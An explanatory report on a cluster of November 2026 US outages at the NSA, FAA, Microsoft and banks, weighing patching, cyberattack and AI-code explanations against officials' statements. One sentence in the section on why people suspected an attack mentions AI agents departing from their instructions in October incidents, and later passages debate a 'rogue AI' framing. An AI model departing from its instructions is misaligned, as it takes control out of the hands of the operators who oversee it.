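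Officials and unnamed sources played down the effect on intelligence gathering. Backup centers around the country could take over some of the work. Inquisitr's *NSA Net goes down, disrupting classified communications, CNN reports* (2026) reports that a current and a former official told CNN the government had other secure ways to reach President Trump, who was traveling in Asia. The outage did not affect intelligence sharing with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the CNN passages in Slashdot's *Highly Classified NSA Network Goes Down* (2026).

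These assurances may be true, but they mostly concern the agency's most urgent work. The agency sent most of its headquarters staff home, so a good deal of ordinary work, such as writing reports and searching old files, has probably gone undone.

The first sources also said there was no evidence of an attack. Two officials told CBS News that this was the position as of noon on Tuesday. That early in the investigation, it may only have meant that nobody had found any yet. Clayton's explanation later that day was a better reason to doubt an attack, because it accounted for the failure without one.

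### Why a classified network is hard to patch and to check

A classified network carries information that the government restricts because its release could harm national security. Only people with a security clearance may use it, on approved computers that are kept in guarded buildings and have no ordinary connection to the internet. When the network links distant sites, encryption devices scramble the data before it leaves the building, so the company that owns the cable can't read it.

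This separation slows patching, because a computer on an isolated network can't download updates automatically as a home computer does. Typically, someone downloads the patch on a separate machine and checks its digital signature, which shows that it came from the vendor and that nobody has altered it. After scanning the file for malicious code, staff carry it across on a disc or send it through a one-way link, a device that lets data in but can't send any out. Only then can they test and install the patch, as any other organization would.

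If a patch fails on a classified network, getting help is also slower. A bank can send its error logs to the vendor within minutes, but an intelligence agency may first have to remove classified details from the logs or find an engineer at the vendor who has a clearance.

The separation does give the NSA more time to patch, because a hacker on the internet can't simply connect to an internal NSA website and attack it. But people can still carry malicious code in and secrets out. In 2008 an infected flash drive spread malicious code to classified US military networks, and in 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden took a large number of files from the NSA. The agency therefore has good reason to patch its internal websites, but usually less reason than a bank to do it within hours.

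Outsiders have almost no way to check what happened. Microsoft's customers could compare the company's incident reports with their own experience, but NSANet has no public users and independent researchers can't test it. The records of the failure are probably classified, and employees who describe them without permission risk losing their jobs or being prosecuted. Reporters therefore depend on official statements and unnamed sources, which are not always independent of each other. In *NSA Down*, Skinner and Miller attribute an explanation to "a U.S. official," but the explanation matches the agency's press release almost word for word.

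### What officials said about the cause

*Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) first reported a possible link between the outage and a series of software upgrades on the network. Clayton then discussed patching in two television appearances on Tuesday. In the more specific one, described in *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026), he tied the NSA's trouble to PHP.

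| Date | Who | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| November 17 | DiMolfetta's article | Possibly a series of software upgrades |
| November 17 | NSA | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |
| November 17 | Clayton, on CNBC | Organizations patching and upgrading legacy systems |
| November 17 | Clayton, on Fox Business | Patches that followed a PHP vulnerability |
| November 18 | An unnamed source familiar with the NSA's response | Clayton's PHP explanation is correct |
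| November 18 | Clayton, to a House committee | "Maintenance and technical changes," for the outages as a group |

These explanations are compatible, because patching an old program during scheduled maintenance sometimes means upgrading it. PHP's developers normally fix only recent versions, so an agency running an older one may have to move its websites to a newer version to get the fix. Code written for the old version may then stop working.

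The NSA explained in its October advisory that PHP "runs directly on web servers." A patch for website software could disrupt a whole network because employees of large organizations often sign in through an internal web page. If the servers behind that page did not restart, people could be locked out of a network that was otherwise working. That would fit Clayton's remark that some systems did not come back up and the agency's worry about sign-ins. Nobody has confirmed that the sign-in system was the part that failed.

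The NSA issued its own, vaguer statement on the first day, when it may have expected a short interruption. It apparently did not revise that statement as the outage continued. Its list of news releases through December 2 includes no other statement about the outage (NSA, 2026).

The agency may have a legitimate reason to say so little. If it names the software on a classified network, foreign spies learn what to study. But Clayton had already named PHP on television, so confirming it would have revealed little more.

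Clayton told the House Homeland Security Committee on November 18 that officials had reached their conclusion "after a great deal of diligence." He was not necessarily retreating from the PHP explanation, because the general phrase "maintenance and technical changes" had to cover the whole series of outages, including the ground stop. Witnesses can discuss classified details with lawmakers in a closed session, so some members may know far more than the public about which systems failed.

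Senator Mark Warner supported Clayton's general explanation on November 17. In a statement quoted by Tucker and Toropin, he said AI was creating pressure to patch flaws "immediately, often all at once," and that this strained "systems that weren't built to handle that pace of change." His wording closely resembles the congressional official's phrase in The Washington Sun, "more than the system was designed for," which is another sign that Warner's office and the Sun's sources may not be independent of each other.

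Warner also said "we still need to get to the bottom of these incidents." His statement was about companies and agencies in general and did not describe what the NSA's staff had done. His team's comment to Fortune was more direct but also gave no technical details.

Clayton returned to the subject on Sunday, November 22, saying, "We are going to have glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" (Francis, 2026, *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages*). Parks (2026), in *Clayton says public should expect tech disruptions amid upgrades but remain ‘resilient’*, attributes the expected trouble to "AI model and computing updates." That phrase could mean updates to fix flaws found by AI models or updates to the models themselves, and it gives no firm information about what went wrong at Fort Meade.

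### Whether the NSA outage fits the patching account

The evidence that a change triggered the outage is good. The NSA said the trouble came during maintenance, and Clayton and one of Matishak's sources both said patching was responsible.

Another person told Matishak that NSANet had been unstable for weeks and that employees were frustrated, but did not say when the instability started. It could have been an earlier stage of the same problem if technicians had been patching PHP since late October, but if the network was already failing before the patching began, the patches may only have made an older fault worse.

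The change was probably a security patch. Clayton, who as director of national intelligence could get reports from the NSA, said on the record that it was. The main weakness in this evidence is that the NSA has never publicly confirmed it.

AI probably found the flaw, though this is less certain. On October 21, PHP's developers issued emergency fixes for two critical vulnerabilities, which security researchers had reported after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). The NSA published its advisory about PHP the same day. If its technicians were installing those fixes in November, they were patching AI-found flaws. Matishak reported that it was unknown whether AI had found the vulnerability, perhaps only because nobody had confirmed which PHP patches were involved. But the technicians could have been installing a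 later fix for a flaw that a person had found.

The evidence for haste is weaker. The outage came 27 days after the advisory, which left time for testing even if moving the patches onto the network took a week. The agency also called the maintenance "scheduled" and "routine," which suggests it wasn't an emergency, although a press office might describe emergency work that way. Neither Clayton nor any named NSA official has said publicly that technicians skipped a test or installed the patches on too many machines at once.

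There was pressure to hurry. Within a week of the October fixes, hackers linked to China had used the PHP flaws against targets in four countries. They compromised 24 firewalls, which filter network traffic, and broke into a network linked to the US government (Corvin, 2026, *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*). The NSA could reasonably have patched its internet-facing systems first and left NSANet until later. In that case, 27 days might have been either a tight schedule or plenty of time for an old network with many internal websites.

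The network's behavior also at least partly fits the Sun's claim that patches had "overwhelmed" systems. The network could carry some of its users but not all of them at once, as one would expect if some servers had failed to restart and the rest had to take on their load. But a latent defect that appears at any restart would look the same from outside, and more time for testing might not have revealed that defect.

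The NSA's computers also went down for three days in 2000, in an outage that did not involve AI. Matishak reports that a software fault and infrastructure problems caused it, and the agency reportedly spent $1.5 million on the repair. Old and overloaded equipment could have turned a modest patching problem into a three-day failure in 2026 as well.

Of the seven outages, this one still fits the patching account best, because officials have publicly supported the account's first two claims and the third is likely. The NSA could clarify the third by saying whether it was installing the October fixes. To settle whether haste was to blame, it would have to disclose how its technicians tested those fixes.

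## How officials ruled out a cyberattack and what the administration said

By the evening of November 17, with the NSA's network also down, some well-known commentators were accusing the government of hiding a cyberattack. Officials said they had no evidence of one. Later findings support the officials' statements about Microsoft and the FAA. For the other five organizations, the public has to rely mostly on denials and brief explanations, though nobody has produced evidence that hackers caused any of the outages.

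### Why people suspected an attack

Email, air travel, the largest bank and an intelligence agency all failed within six days, and a hostile government that wanted to disrupt American life might well choose those targets. Recent news had also primed people to suspect hackers. In October, experts blamed new AI models for a growing wave of attacks (Forlini, 2026, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*). That month's incidents ranged from hackers using a decade-old PHP flaw to AI agents departing from their instructions (Lake, 2026, *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*).

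On November 13, the day of the ground stop, the FBI issued an advisory about intrusions in which hackers had used AI. Distributed Thinking Systems' blog post *ARTEX and the November Outages* (2026) accepts that the intrusions were real but argues that a "crowded calendar" is not enough to link them to the outages.

Another real attack came to light on Monday, November 16, the day of the Chase and United outages. Researchers at the security firm Report URI found malicious code on the websites of 178 organizations, including Zoom, the BBC, CNN, IKEA and the bank HSBC, according to *Cyber attack hits 178 major websites* (Matthews, 2026). The hackers exploited a vulnerability in an Optimizely service that companies use to test different versions of their web pages, rather than breaking into each organization separately. The clients' own sites then delivered the code to visitors.

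Optimizely confirmed the breach that evening and said it had removed the code. The code could copy payment card details, attack iPhones and iPads, and replace cryptocurrency wallet addresses to send payments to the hackers, according to Greig (2026), in *Website management platform Optimizely confirms hackers put malicious code into customer sites*. Report URI traced about $7,000 in stolen cryptocurrency.

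This attack is a poor explanation for the outages. The code ran in visitors' browsers, not on the systems that hold bank balances or carry radar data. Thieves who copy card numbers from a checkout page also need that page to keep working.

President Trump did little to calm worried people. Asked in Manila about the Chase outage, he said "things like that happen" (Price and Cooper, 2026, *Rubio says 'zero' information that US outages are linked*). His former press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said the White House had to explain more. The right-wing commentator Laura Loomer wrote that "our leaders are lying to us" and called the outages a coordinated attack, but presented no evidence. Meghan McCain, a conservative who often disagrees with Trump, wrote that nobody who had lived through COVID believed the outages were a coincidence.

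### The denial-of-service argument

Matthew Andriani made a more technical case for suspicion. Andriani runs MazeBolt, a company that tests its customers' defenses against denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unusable by flooding it with traffic from many machines. In *If it looks like a DDoS attack*, a commentary published on November 17, Andriani (2026) argued that the failures at Microsoft, the FAA and the banks looked like such attacks and that officials had dismissed the possibility too quickly. Andriani did not claim to know that an attack had happened.

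Andriani's best example was the FAA, where a flood of connection attempts overwhelmed network equipment until legitimate data could not get through. The commentary calls this "the textbook definition" of a denial-of-service attack. Andriani added that three industries had suffered failures in five days and that companies have a motive to avoid the word "attack," because it brings questions from regulators, investors and customers.

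The description of the FAA's flood is accurate, but the definition leaves out the attacker, and faulty equipment can also flood a network. Investigators traced this flood to a device that a technician had just turned on inside a private network that the public can't reach. The flood was also tiny compared with deliberate attacks, at about 250 messages a second. Those attacks can reach millions of requests a second.

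The argument is even weaker for Microsoft and Chase. Microsoft reported increased traffic on its email servers, but the increase came from its own rerouting rather than a flood of outside requests. Andriani cited Microsoft's early explanation, a network upgrade, although the company had published a preliminary report on the July defect two days earlier. At Chase, flooding the bank's public website would be unlikely to cause the reported trouble with ATMs and branch transactions. Andriani did not discuss the NSA, but the same objection applies there because outsiders can't reach NSANet over the internet.

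Andriani's point about motives is fair, but companies also have reasons to be honest. A listed company that lies to investors about a serious attack risks fraud claims. Some executives might rather blame skilled hackers than admit that their own staff installed a defect.

MazeBolt would gain if more executives feared these attacks. Fortune disclosed this above the article, and also disclosed that the company had commissioned a survey Andriani cites. Andriani moves from the November outages to whether readers' own defenses would hold, and says the cause of an outage matters less than its impact. But the cause matters a great deal to anyone trying to prevent the next outage, because better protection against floods of outside traffic would not have helped with Microsoft's July defect.

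### How investigators tell an attack from a fault

Investigators usually start with logs, which can show who signed in, which commands they ran and which settings they changed. If an administrator's account changed a setting at 3 a.m., investigators check whether the administrator was working then and whether anyone had approved the change. Hackers often use stolen passwords, so a sign-in that looks normal may be an intruder's. They may also delete logs to hide what they did, so careful organizations send copies to a separate machine.

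Traffic records show how much data arrived, where it came from and when, which helps distinguish an attack from a fault. In a denial-of-service attack, traffic normally surges before the service fails. If a fault caused the failure, traffic may rise only afterward, as customers keep retrying. Traffic from thousands of unfamiliar addresses around the world suggests an attack, while traffic from one malfunctioning device inside the network suggests a fault.

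Next, investigators compare the time the failure began with the organization's list of recent changes. A failure that begins minutes after an engineer installs something is probably the result of that change, though an attacker could strike during maintenance to avoid notice. If undoing the change restores service, that is much stronger evidence that the change caused the failure.

Even that does not rule out an attack, because the change itself can be malicious. In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, which thousands of customers had installed. Removing such an update might restore a broken service just as removing a faulty one would. Investigators therefore also compare the installed software with the vendor's original code and look for unexpected connections to outside machines.

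The ground stop meets most of these criteria for a fault. The flood had a known source, it began during an installation, and blocking two sites stabilized the network. The FBI helped test the routers over the following weekend. Microsoft's servers recovered as engineers replaced the July code, and the company could explain how that code had made the servers freeze.

An FBI official traced the Chase outage to a software release that the bank had rolled out earlier that Monday, according to a Fox Business report cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *The Trump White House is starting to admit AI is breaking the internet*. The official had presumably seen the bank's records of recent changes or spoken to someone who had.

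In its public statement about a "software bug," Chase did not mention a release. If the official was right, a change triggered the outage, which answers the first question in the four-link test. The official's account also makes it less likely that an old bug surfaced without a recent change, but it does not show whether the release was a security patch.

### How much "no evidence" meant within days

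Finding no evidence of a cyberattack is a stronger reason to rule one out when the search was thorough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an investigator starts out thinking there is a 10 percent chance of an attack. If a few days of searching would uncover a real attack four times out of five, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 2 percent. If the search would uncover a real attack only one time in five, the chance falls only to about 8 percent.

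The first denials came before anyone could have searched thoroughly. The White House said on the evening of the ground stop that it had no indication of a "nefarious act," according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop* (2026). Andriani was right that such a first-day statement does not rule out an attack. But by the time the commentary appeared, investigators had located the flood and examined the routers, which made the denial about the FAA much more reliable.

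Officials knew less about some of the other failures. They commented on the NSA outage while the network was still having problems. United and Marriott said they had seen no sign of an attack but never explained what had gone wrong, so outsiders have no known cause to check those denials against. Apple did give a cause, an internal update.

The government also depends heavily on what companies choose to share. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said he had asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of his department that helps companies defend themselves, and was told that it saw no evidence of an attack and that the incidents seemed unrelated (Backus, 2026, *Megyn Kelly rips Markwayne Mullin over tech outage remark*). KSL's *Takeaways from Mullin's testimony on cyber outages, the Texas-LSU flight and immigration* notes that CISA had been without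 a Senate-confirmed leader since early 2025 and had lost staff to budget cuts. A weakened agency is more likely to miss signs of an attack, though that doesn't mean CISA's answer was wrong.

Early denials of a cyberattack have held up in similar cases. After the nationwide ground stop of January 2023, a preliminary FAA review found that contractors had accidentally deleted files while trying to synchronize a live database with its backup, according to HSToday's *Contract Personnel Responsible for Outage That Grounded Flights, FAA Says*. In February 2024 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security looked into a failure of AT&T's mobile network, which the company had blamed that same day on a software update (This Week in Amateur Radio's *FBI and Homeland Security are looking into the AT&T cellular outage* (2024)). A later federal investigation found that a configuration error, not an attack,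 had caused the failure.

Attacks can take longer to recognize. Organizers of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea needed two days to confirm that hackers had disrupted their computers during the opening ceremony. Stuxnet, a malicious program discovered in 2010, damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings, so the damage looked like equipment failure. An attack hidden as carefully in November 2026 could have escaped the first week's checks. But it would have been odd for an attacker trying to stay hidden to attract so much attention by hitting seven famous organizations in six days.

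The denials have grown stronger over time. The FAA's detailed account in December still pointed to a bad installation, and no criminal group or foreign government has offered credible proof that it caused an outage. In a December 3 commentary, *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026) still assumed that the outages were not attacks.

### What Rubio, Clayton and Mullin said

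Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton and Mullin made the administration's main public statements. Rubio spoke in Manila on Tuesday evening, Washington time, so Hürriyet Daily News' *Rubio says no evidence recent tech outages are linked or 'nefarious'* dates his remarks to November 18. Clayton, Mullin and the FBI's deputy director, Christopher Raia, testified on Wednesday at the House Homeland Security Committee's yearly hearing on threats.

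| Date | Speaker | On an attack | On the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 16 | Mullin, on Fox News | "98% certainty" that it was not one | A contact's theory that AI was responsible; incidents "all individually unrelated" |
| November 17 | Mullin, to reporters | "98 percent certainty" | "New technology" on "really old computer systems" |
| November 17 | Clayton, on Fox Business | "Not seeing this as a cyber attack incident" | Security upgrades that ran long or hit snags |
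| November 17 | Rubio, in Manila | "Zero evidence" of hackers, criminals or another state | "Distinct" incidents, with "no reason to believe" they were related |
| November 18 | Clayton, to the House | Not "a coordinated or state sponsored attack" | "Maintenance and technical changes" |
| November 18 | Mullin, to the House | "98% confident" that adversaries were not involved | Unrelated incidents |

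Rubio made the broadest claim. According to *Rubio insists ‘zero evidence’ that widespread US tech outages, cyberattacks are linked* (Nava, 2026), he told reporters that the incidents were "different in their causation," but also that officials knew the reason only in "some cases." If some causes were still unknown, he could not yet know that every cause was different, though he could say that nobody had found a link.

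Clayton was more careful. He told the committee that the public should ask questions about the timing, and he limited his conclusion to "what we know today" (Gooding, 2026, *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*). The phrase "coordinated or state sponsored" would not by itself exclude a lone criminal who attacked one company, but Clayton addressed that possibility by attributing the outages to maintenance and changes.

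Mullin probably just meant that he was nearly sure when he said 98 percent. He gave the same figure on three consecutive days, during which the NSA's network failed and investigators learned more about the earlier outages. Either development should have changed a calculated estimate at least slightly.

At the hearing, Mullin also defended the government's response to the ground stop. He said more than 4,000 aircraft had landed without an incident and called that "a great success." The figure shows that controllers handled the emergency safely, but it isn't evidence of what caused it or of whether officials had explained it well.

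#### How the public and private accounts overlap

Officials at the hearing tied the outages to routine maintenance and patching, according to *Security officials tell Congress tech outages are not malicious* (DiMolfetta, 2026), an article in the trade publication Nextgov. Bank executives and NSA officials reportedly blamed patching in private, too. In both accounts, at least some organizations disrupted their own systems while trying to maintain or protect them.

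"Routine" suggests the ordinary monthly patch cycle, while the private account describes a flood of urgent patches for AI-found flaws. Officials needed broad words to cover the FAA's new router as well, but "maintenance" also sounds less alarming than saying there was too little time to fix dangerous flaws.

Reports of what Rubio said about AI also differ. According to Nava, he declined to speculate when reporters asked what role AI had played. But One News Page's *Rubio Denies Malign Cause for Tech Outages* (2026), a summary of coverage by The New York Times and others, reports that he suggested a rush to patch flaws exposed by AI might explain the failures. Both could be accurate if Rubio refused to blame AI itself but talked about patches in another answer. The summary is second-hand, so it can't show exactly how strongly he linked the patches to the outages.

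It is even less clear what Mullin was referring to in his remark about old computers. Tangermann treats the remark as similar to the patching account, because Mullin said that new technology had overwhelmed the old systems. But "new technology" would be an odd name for a security patch. The phrase better fits the ground stop, in which a new device flooded an old network. Mullin had also been closely involved in the response to that failure.

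### Mullin's "superintelligence" remark

Mullin's best-known comment came on Monday, November 16, when Fox News host Sean Hannity asked him whether people were right to be suspicious of AI. *Homeland Security Head Says Huge Outages Are Linked to AI* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes his answer at length. Mullin said he had asked "one guy in the tech industry" what could be causing the outages. The man had asked not to be named, and Mullin said only that "it's not Elon," meaning Elon Musk.

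According to Mullin, the man replied, "I believe it's the SI," reasoning that existing programs were not built to keep up with its speed. Mullin then described a program that can write code and "self-fixes." He compared this to a change order on a house, a builder's term for altering the plans after work has begun, and said, "When you change one thing on a house, everything else starts changing." He said the explanation "kind of makes sense to me."

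"SI" stands for "super intelligence," the term that an executive order of September 29, 2026, directed federal agencies to use for AI. AI researchers normally use it for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, so a viewer could have thought the Homeland Security secretary was announcing that one existed. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changed the wording without changing the legal definition. In October the State Department ordered the same wording in all its official communications, according to Nextgov.

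Mullin therefore almost certainly meant ordinary AI. Hannity had asked about AI, programs that write and correct code are common, and nothing else in Mullin's answer suggests a system beyond human ability. It is less clear whether the unnamed man said "SI" himself or Mullin changed "AI" to the administration's term when he repeated the conversation.

The man's theory, as Mullin described it, also differs from the patching account, in which people install the fixes. In the man's theory, AI changes the code itself, with unintended effects elsewhere. Mullin did not name an organization where this had happened, and the man was apparently guessing, without knowledge of any particular outage.

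Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, responded, "How about we get some facts before just saying stuff?" But the AI researcher and critic Gary Marcus told Lichtenberg that he had the same intuition as Mullin's contact and doubted that the companies were being fully candid. Lichtenberg pointed out that proving it would be harder. Marcus suggested that outside researchers might find evidence in public logs.

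#### Whether "rogue AI" was a fair description

Fortune ran Lichtenberg's article under the more dramatic claim that the White House was "starting to admit" that readers' bank accounts and airline tickets were "under attack from rogue AI." Mullin did not use the word "rogue" in the quoted exchange, and in the same interview he said he was 98 percent certain there was no cyberattack. "Admit" is also wrong, because he was repeating a stranger's theory, not revealing something the government had known.

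"Rogue" usually describes an AI system that acts against its operators' wishes. The program in Mullin's example fixes code, as its operators want, and causes trouble by accident. Lichtenberg acknowledges this in the article, writing that Mullin's description sounded more like the companies' explanations than like a rogue superintelligence. The article also attributes the theory to an unnamed contact, but the short summary Fortune supplied for search engines and shared links leaves the contact out.

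The Daily Beast made the same unsupported inference. In *Trump Goon Drops New Chaos Theory After Speaking to ‘One Guy’*, Neal (2026) wrote that Mullin thought a "rogue" AI platform could be behind the outages, though the headline did make clear that he had a single source.

Fortune gave the same page two other titles. In the title for shared links, the White House was starting to admit that "AI is breaking the internet," which leaves out the attack but keeps the admission. The title for browsers and search engines, "Homeland Security chief floats AI as the cause of outages," was accurate.

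## Whether AI tools or AI-written code caused the failures

According to the patching account, AI found real flaws and people broke their own systems by rushing to fix them. In two other explanations, AI itself was at fault. Some commentators connected the ground stop to SMART, an AI tool that the FAA had just expanded nationwide. Others argued that companies had replaced experienced developers with code from language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and that this caused the November outages. The router findings make SMART a very unlikely cause, but AI-written code is harder to rule out because no organization has said who or what wrote the software that failed.

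### Why suspicion fell on SMART

SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) predicts where too many flights will converge and suggests other routes or departure times, using about 200 data streams, such as weather, flight paths and controller staffing. A team at a single site near Washington studies the results and sends recommendations to the FAA's command center, according to *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026). The command center passes them on to controllers, who still direct the planes.

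The FAA chose the startup Air Space Intelligence (ASI) to build the $875 million system. The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the June press release announcing the contract, describes SMART as one part of new software for the command center. Controllers began using SMART for the airspace over Washington, D.C., on September 21, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026). The FAA extended it to the airspace of all 22 en route centers on November 10. The agency said the Washington trial had helped reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of ten minutes. If that count covers the full seven weeks before the expansion, the tool affected an average of fewer than four flights a day.

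The ground stop came three days after the expansion. Slashdot had posted its item that morning under the joking label "from the what-could-possibly-go-wrong dept." Tangermann (2026), in *Entire US Airspace Shut Down*, asked whether the timing was a coincidence, and TMZ, in *FAA Rolled Out New A.I. Traffic Tool Days Before Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), said the timing was "raising some eyebrows."

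Besides the dates, the only support in Tangermann's article for Futurism was an answer from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin. When a reporter asked him about SMART on live television, Mullin said, "We're looking at that." Tangermann wrote that Mullin had "admitted" this, but Mullin was speaking in the first hours of the failure, when officials were checking every possibility, so his answer is weak evidence that SMART was the cause. Later that day, Mullin said investigators had found no sign that AI was involved. ASI also denied that its products, or their connection to FAA systems, had caused the stop.

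On October 13, before the outages, House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to examine SMART. They wrote that controllers and other safety staff had received little training on the tool and that it might "hallucinate safety-critical information," meaning invent facts. Those are fair concerns about a new system, but a hallucination would probably show up as bad advice, such as a route through a thunderstorm, and would not make radar and radio signals come and go at 17 centers.

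### What the router findings leave for SMART to explain

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy rejected the theory that the AI system SMART caused the ground stop on the evening it happened. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, reports that Duffy's reason was that SMART does not connect to STARS, which controllers near airports use to follow aircraft, or to ERAM, which controllers at the en route centers use. "There's no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened," Duffy said.

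This was too confident for the first evening, when officials were still looking for the cause. Duffy also did not say whether SMART used the part that failed, the telecommunications network that carries radar and radio signals to the centers. The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the tool as a cloud-based "planning layer that works alongside existing FAA systems." Some of its data may well cross the network, and in principle a program that requested too much data could help overload old equipment.

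The investigators' findings make it very unlikely that SMART caused the failure. They traced the flood of messages to a device in El Dorado, Arkansas, and the network stabilized when the contractor blocked that site and one in Texas. The SMART team doesn't work at either site. The Associated Press reports that the El Dorado installation had already failed once on October 21, almost three weeks before SMART went nationwide. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told Congress that the cause was a bad installation on a faulty fiber line, which would explain the failure without any AI tool being involved.

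The theory persisted in at least one article after the evidence no longer supported it. Tangermann's November 18 article on the patching account said that suspicions about AI "appear to be warranted" and linked its mention of the ground stop to the earlier story about SMART. That story gave a different theory, which did not involve patching.

### The argument about lost developers

The broader complaint is that companies have cut the people who understood their systems and now rely on AI to write code that people understand less well. Tim Allen, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, made this case to a general audience in *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (2026). Allen says AI is linked to the outages indirectly, through hype that has led executives into bad decisions and weakened the government's security. Allen also thinks engineers are losing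 their skills, and admits having approved code without reading it carefully enough.

A good version of the argument is that AI tools may break old systems because engineers never wrote down much of what they know about them. Someone who has run an email service for fifteen years may remember that two programs share a server, or that one must restart before the other. A language model can read the code, but the code may not record why an engineer added a strange-looking line in 2014. If an AI tool or a newcomer deletes the line because it seems useless, the system may fail the next time the problem it was added to fix comes back.

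Code review is the next weak point. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* (2026) uses "comprehension debt" for the growing body of AI-written code that engineers have not had time to understand. In *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026), Chris Woodruff, a software developer who teaches workshops on AI coding tools, describes a hypothetical team of eight that has 40 hours a week to review 80 proposed changes, or half an hour for each. If AI triples the number of changes and the hours stay the same, each gets ten minutes, which is not enough to understand 300 lines of unfamiliar code. Woodruff adds that managers count the features a team ships and reward nobody for rejecting a change they couldn't explain.

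Finally, a smaller staff may take longer to repair a failure, whether people or AI wrote the code. *微软全球宕机30小时，AI替代员工裁到大动脉？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan (新智元), applies this to Microsoft. Its main source is a post on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees who have verified where they work. The employee wrote that a rollback that once took 45 minutes had taken five hours during the outage. Most of the senior engineers who knew how the older layers fit together had left, the employee wrote, and the remaining staff were stuck on a conference call at 3 a.m. facing "black boxes." The employee also wrote that management had spent two years rewarding new AI features, while people who kept old systems running could not get promoted.

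### What is known about Microsoft's staff and code

Microsoft is the only one of the seven organizations with much public evidence on either point. Less than three weeks before the outage, it offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees, or 27 percent of its workforce, according to Stevenson (2026), in *Microsoft's Self-Inflicted Outage Follows Plan to Cut Quarter of Workforce*. The headline implies a link between the buyouts and the outage, but not everyone offered a buyout would necessarily accept. The departures also take effect only at the end of the year, according to Xinzhiyuan, so people who accepted were probably still employed on November 12. Earlier layoffs are a more plausible cause. Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, reports that Microsoft had laid off or pushed out thousands of workers over the past year.

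*Joyless and demoralizing* (Kerr, 2026) reported on November 9, before the outage, that Microsoft workers had published an open letter saying that the forced use of AI tools was making "our morale, work, and products worse." The letter is more persuasive than complaints made after the outage, because its writers were not looking for someone to blame for it. But a general decline in quality, even if it is real, doesn't identify the cause of one defect.

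The Blind post is more specific but fits the facts less well. It says the people who wrote the code had left two years earlier, but Microsoft began installing the defective fix in July 2026. The employee may have meant the much older code around it. The slow rollback also probably mattered less than it sounds, because undoing recent changes could not remove a defect from July. With a faster rollback, engineers would have learned sooner that they were looking in the wrong place, which at best might have saved about four of the 15 hours they needed to start deploying a repair.

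Internal memos give a more reliable picture of the confusion. Landymore, citing Reuters' account of them, reports that Microsoft vice president Amanda Silver compared the recovery to the "fog of war." Engineers exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, and the data they needed was scattered across several tracking systems. Experienced staff might have known where to look, though scattered data slows them down too. Executives who approved staff cuts also have little reason to blame those cuts in a memo.

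Microsoft now wants to resolve global failures within an hour, partly by giving engineers more AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). Landymore is suspicious of this plan. But searching logs is a safer job for an agent than changing a live system, and the memos suggest that the engineers lost time searching.

Microsoft's early denial that AI was involved does not clearly cover AI-written code or AI-found flaws. *Microsoft apologises for 24-hour global outage, blames tech glitch* (Gupta, 2026) reports that the company ruled out "AI agents," while Windows Central's *"We are deeply sorry" Microsoft apologizes for major outage* (2026) says it insisted that AI in general was not the cause. An agent that changes a setting on a running server is very different from a coding tool that drafted part of a fix in July, which an engineer then approved.

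Some of AI's critics accept the denial. Betteridge (2026), in *Ten Blue Links*, thinks Microsoft was "most likely right" that AI-created code did not fail, and criticizes the company's priorities instead. Microsoft had committed to spending $190 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, largely for AI, while cutting staff. Woodruff goes further, saying people had written, reviewed and tested all the software that failed in November "the old way." That claim is as unsupported as the opposite one, because Microsoft has not said whether its engineers used AI to write the July fix, and JPMorgan Chase and Apple have not said who wrote the software behind their outages.

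Of the failures Allen includes, the ground stop fits the argument least. An experienced technician, not a language model or a new hire, installed the device in El Dorado, and the trouble came from equipment and its configuration. A shortage of people who understood the old network could have made the flood harder to stop, but no investigator has said so.

### Whether AI-assisted code fails more often

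If AI-written code broke more often than code written by people, it would be a more likely cause of any particular outage. Woodruff cites three sets of figures that suggest it does, though none is conclusive.

One set is from DORA, Google's research program on how companies build and release software. The other two are from Faros AI and CodeRabbit, which sell tools to software teams. Both companies count problems per pull request, a proposed change to a program that another person normally reviews before it takes effect.

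| Source | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, 2025 | How AI use relates to software delivery | More AI use went with more output but less stable releases |
| Faros AI | About 22,000 developers | On teams that used AI heavily, incidents per pull request rose 242.7 percent and review took about five times as long |
| CodeRabbit | 470 open-source pull requests | An average of 10.83 issues in AI-generated ones and 6.45 in human ones |

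The Faros AI figure is the most alarming. An increase of 242.7 percent means about 3.4 times as many incidents for each change. A team with that increase that also made twice as many changes would have nearly seven times as many incidents in total. But teams that adopt AI heavily may have more incidents for other reasons, such as working on newer products or being under more pressure to release quickly. DORA's result is also a correlation, so it has the same weakness.

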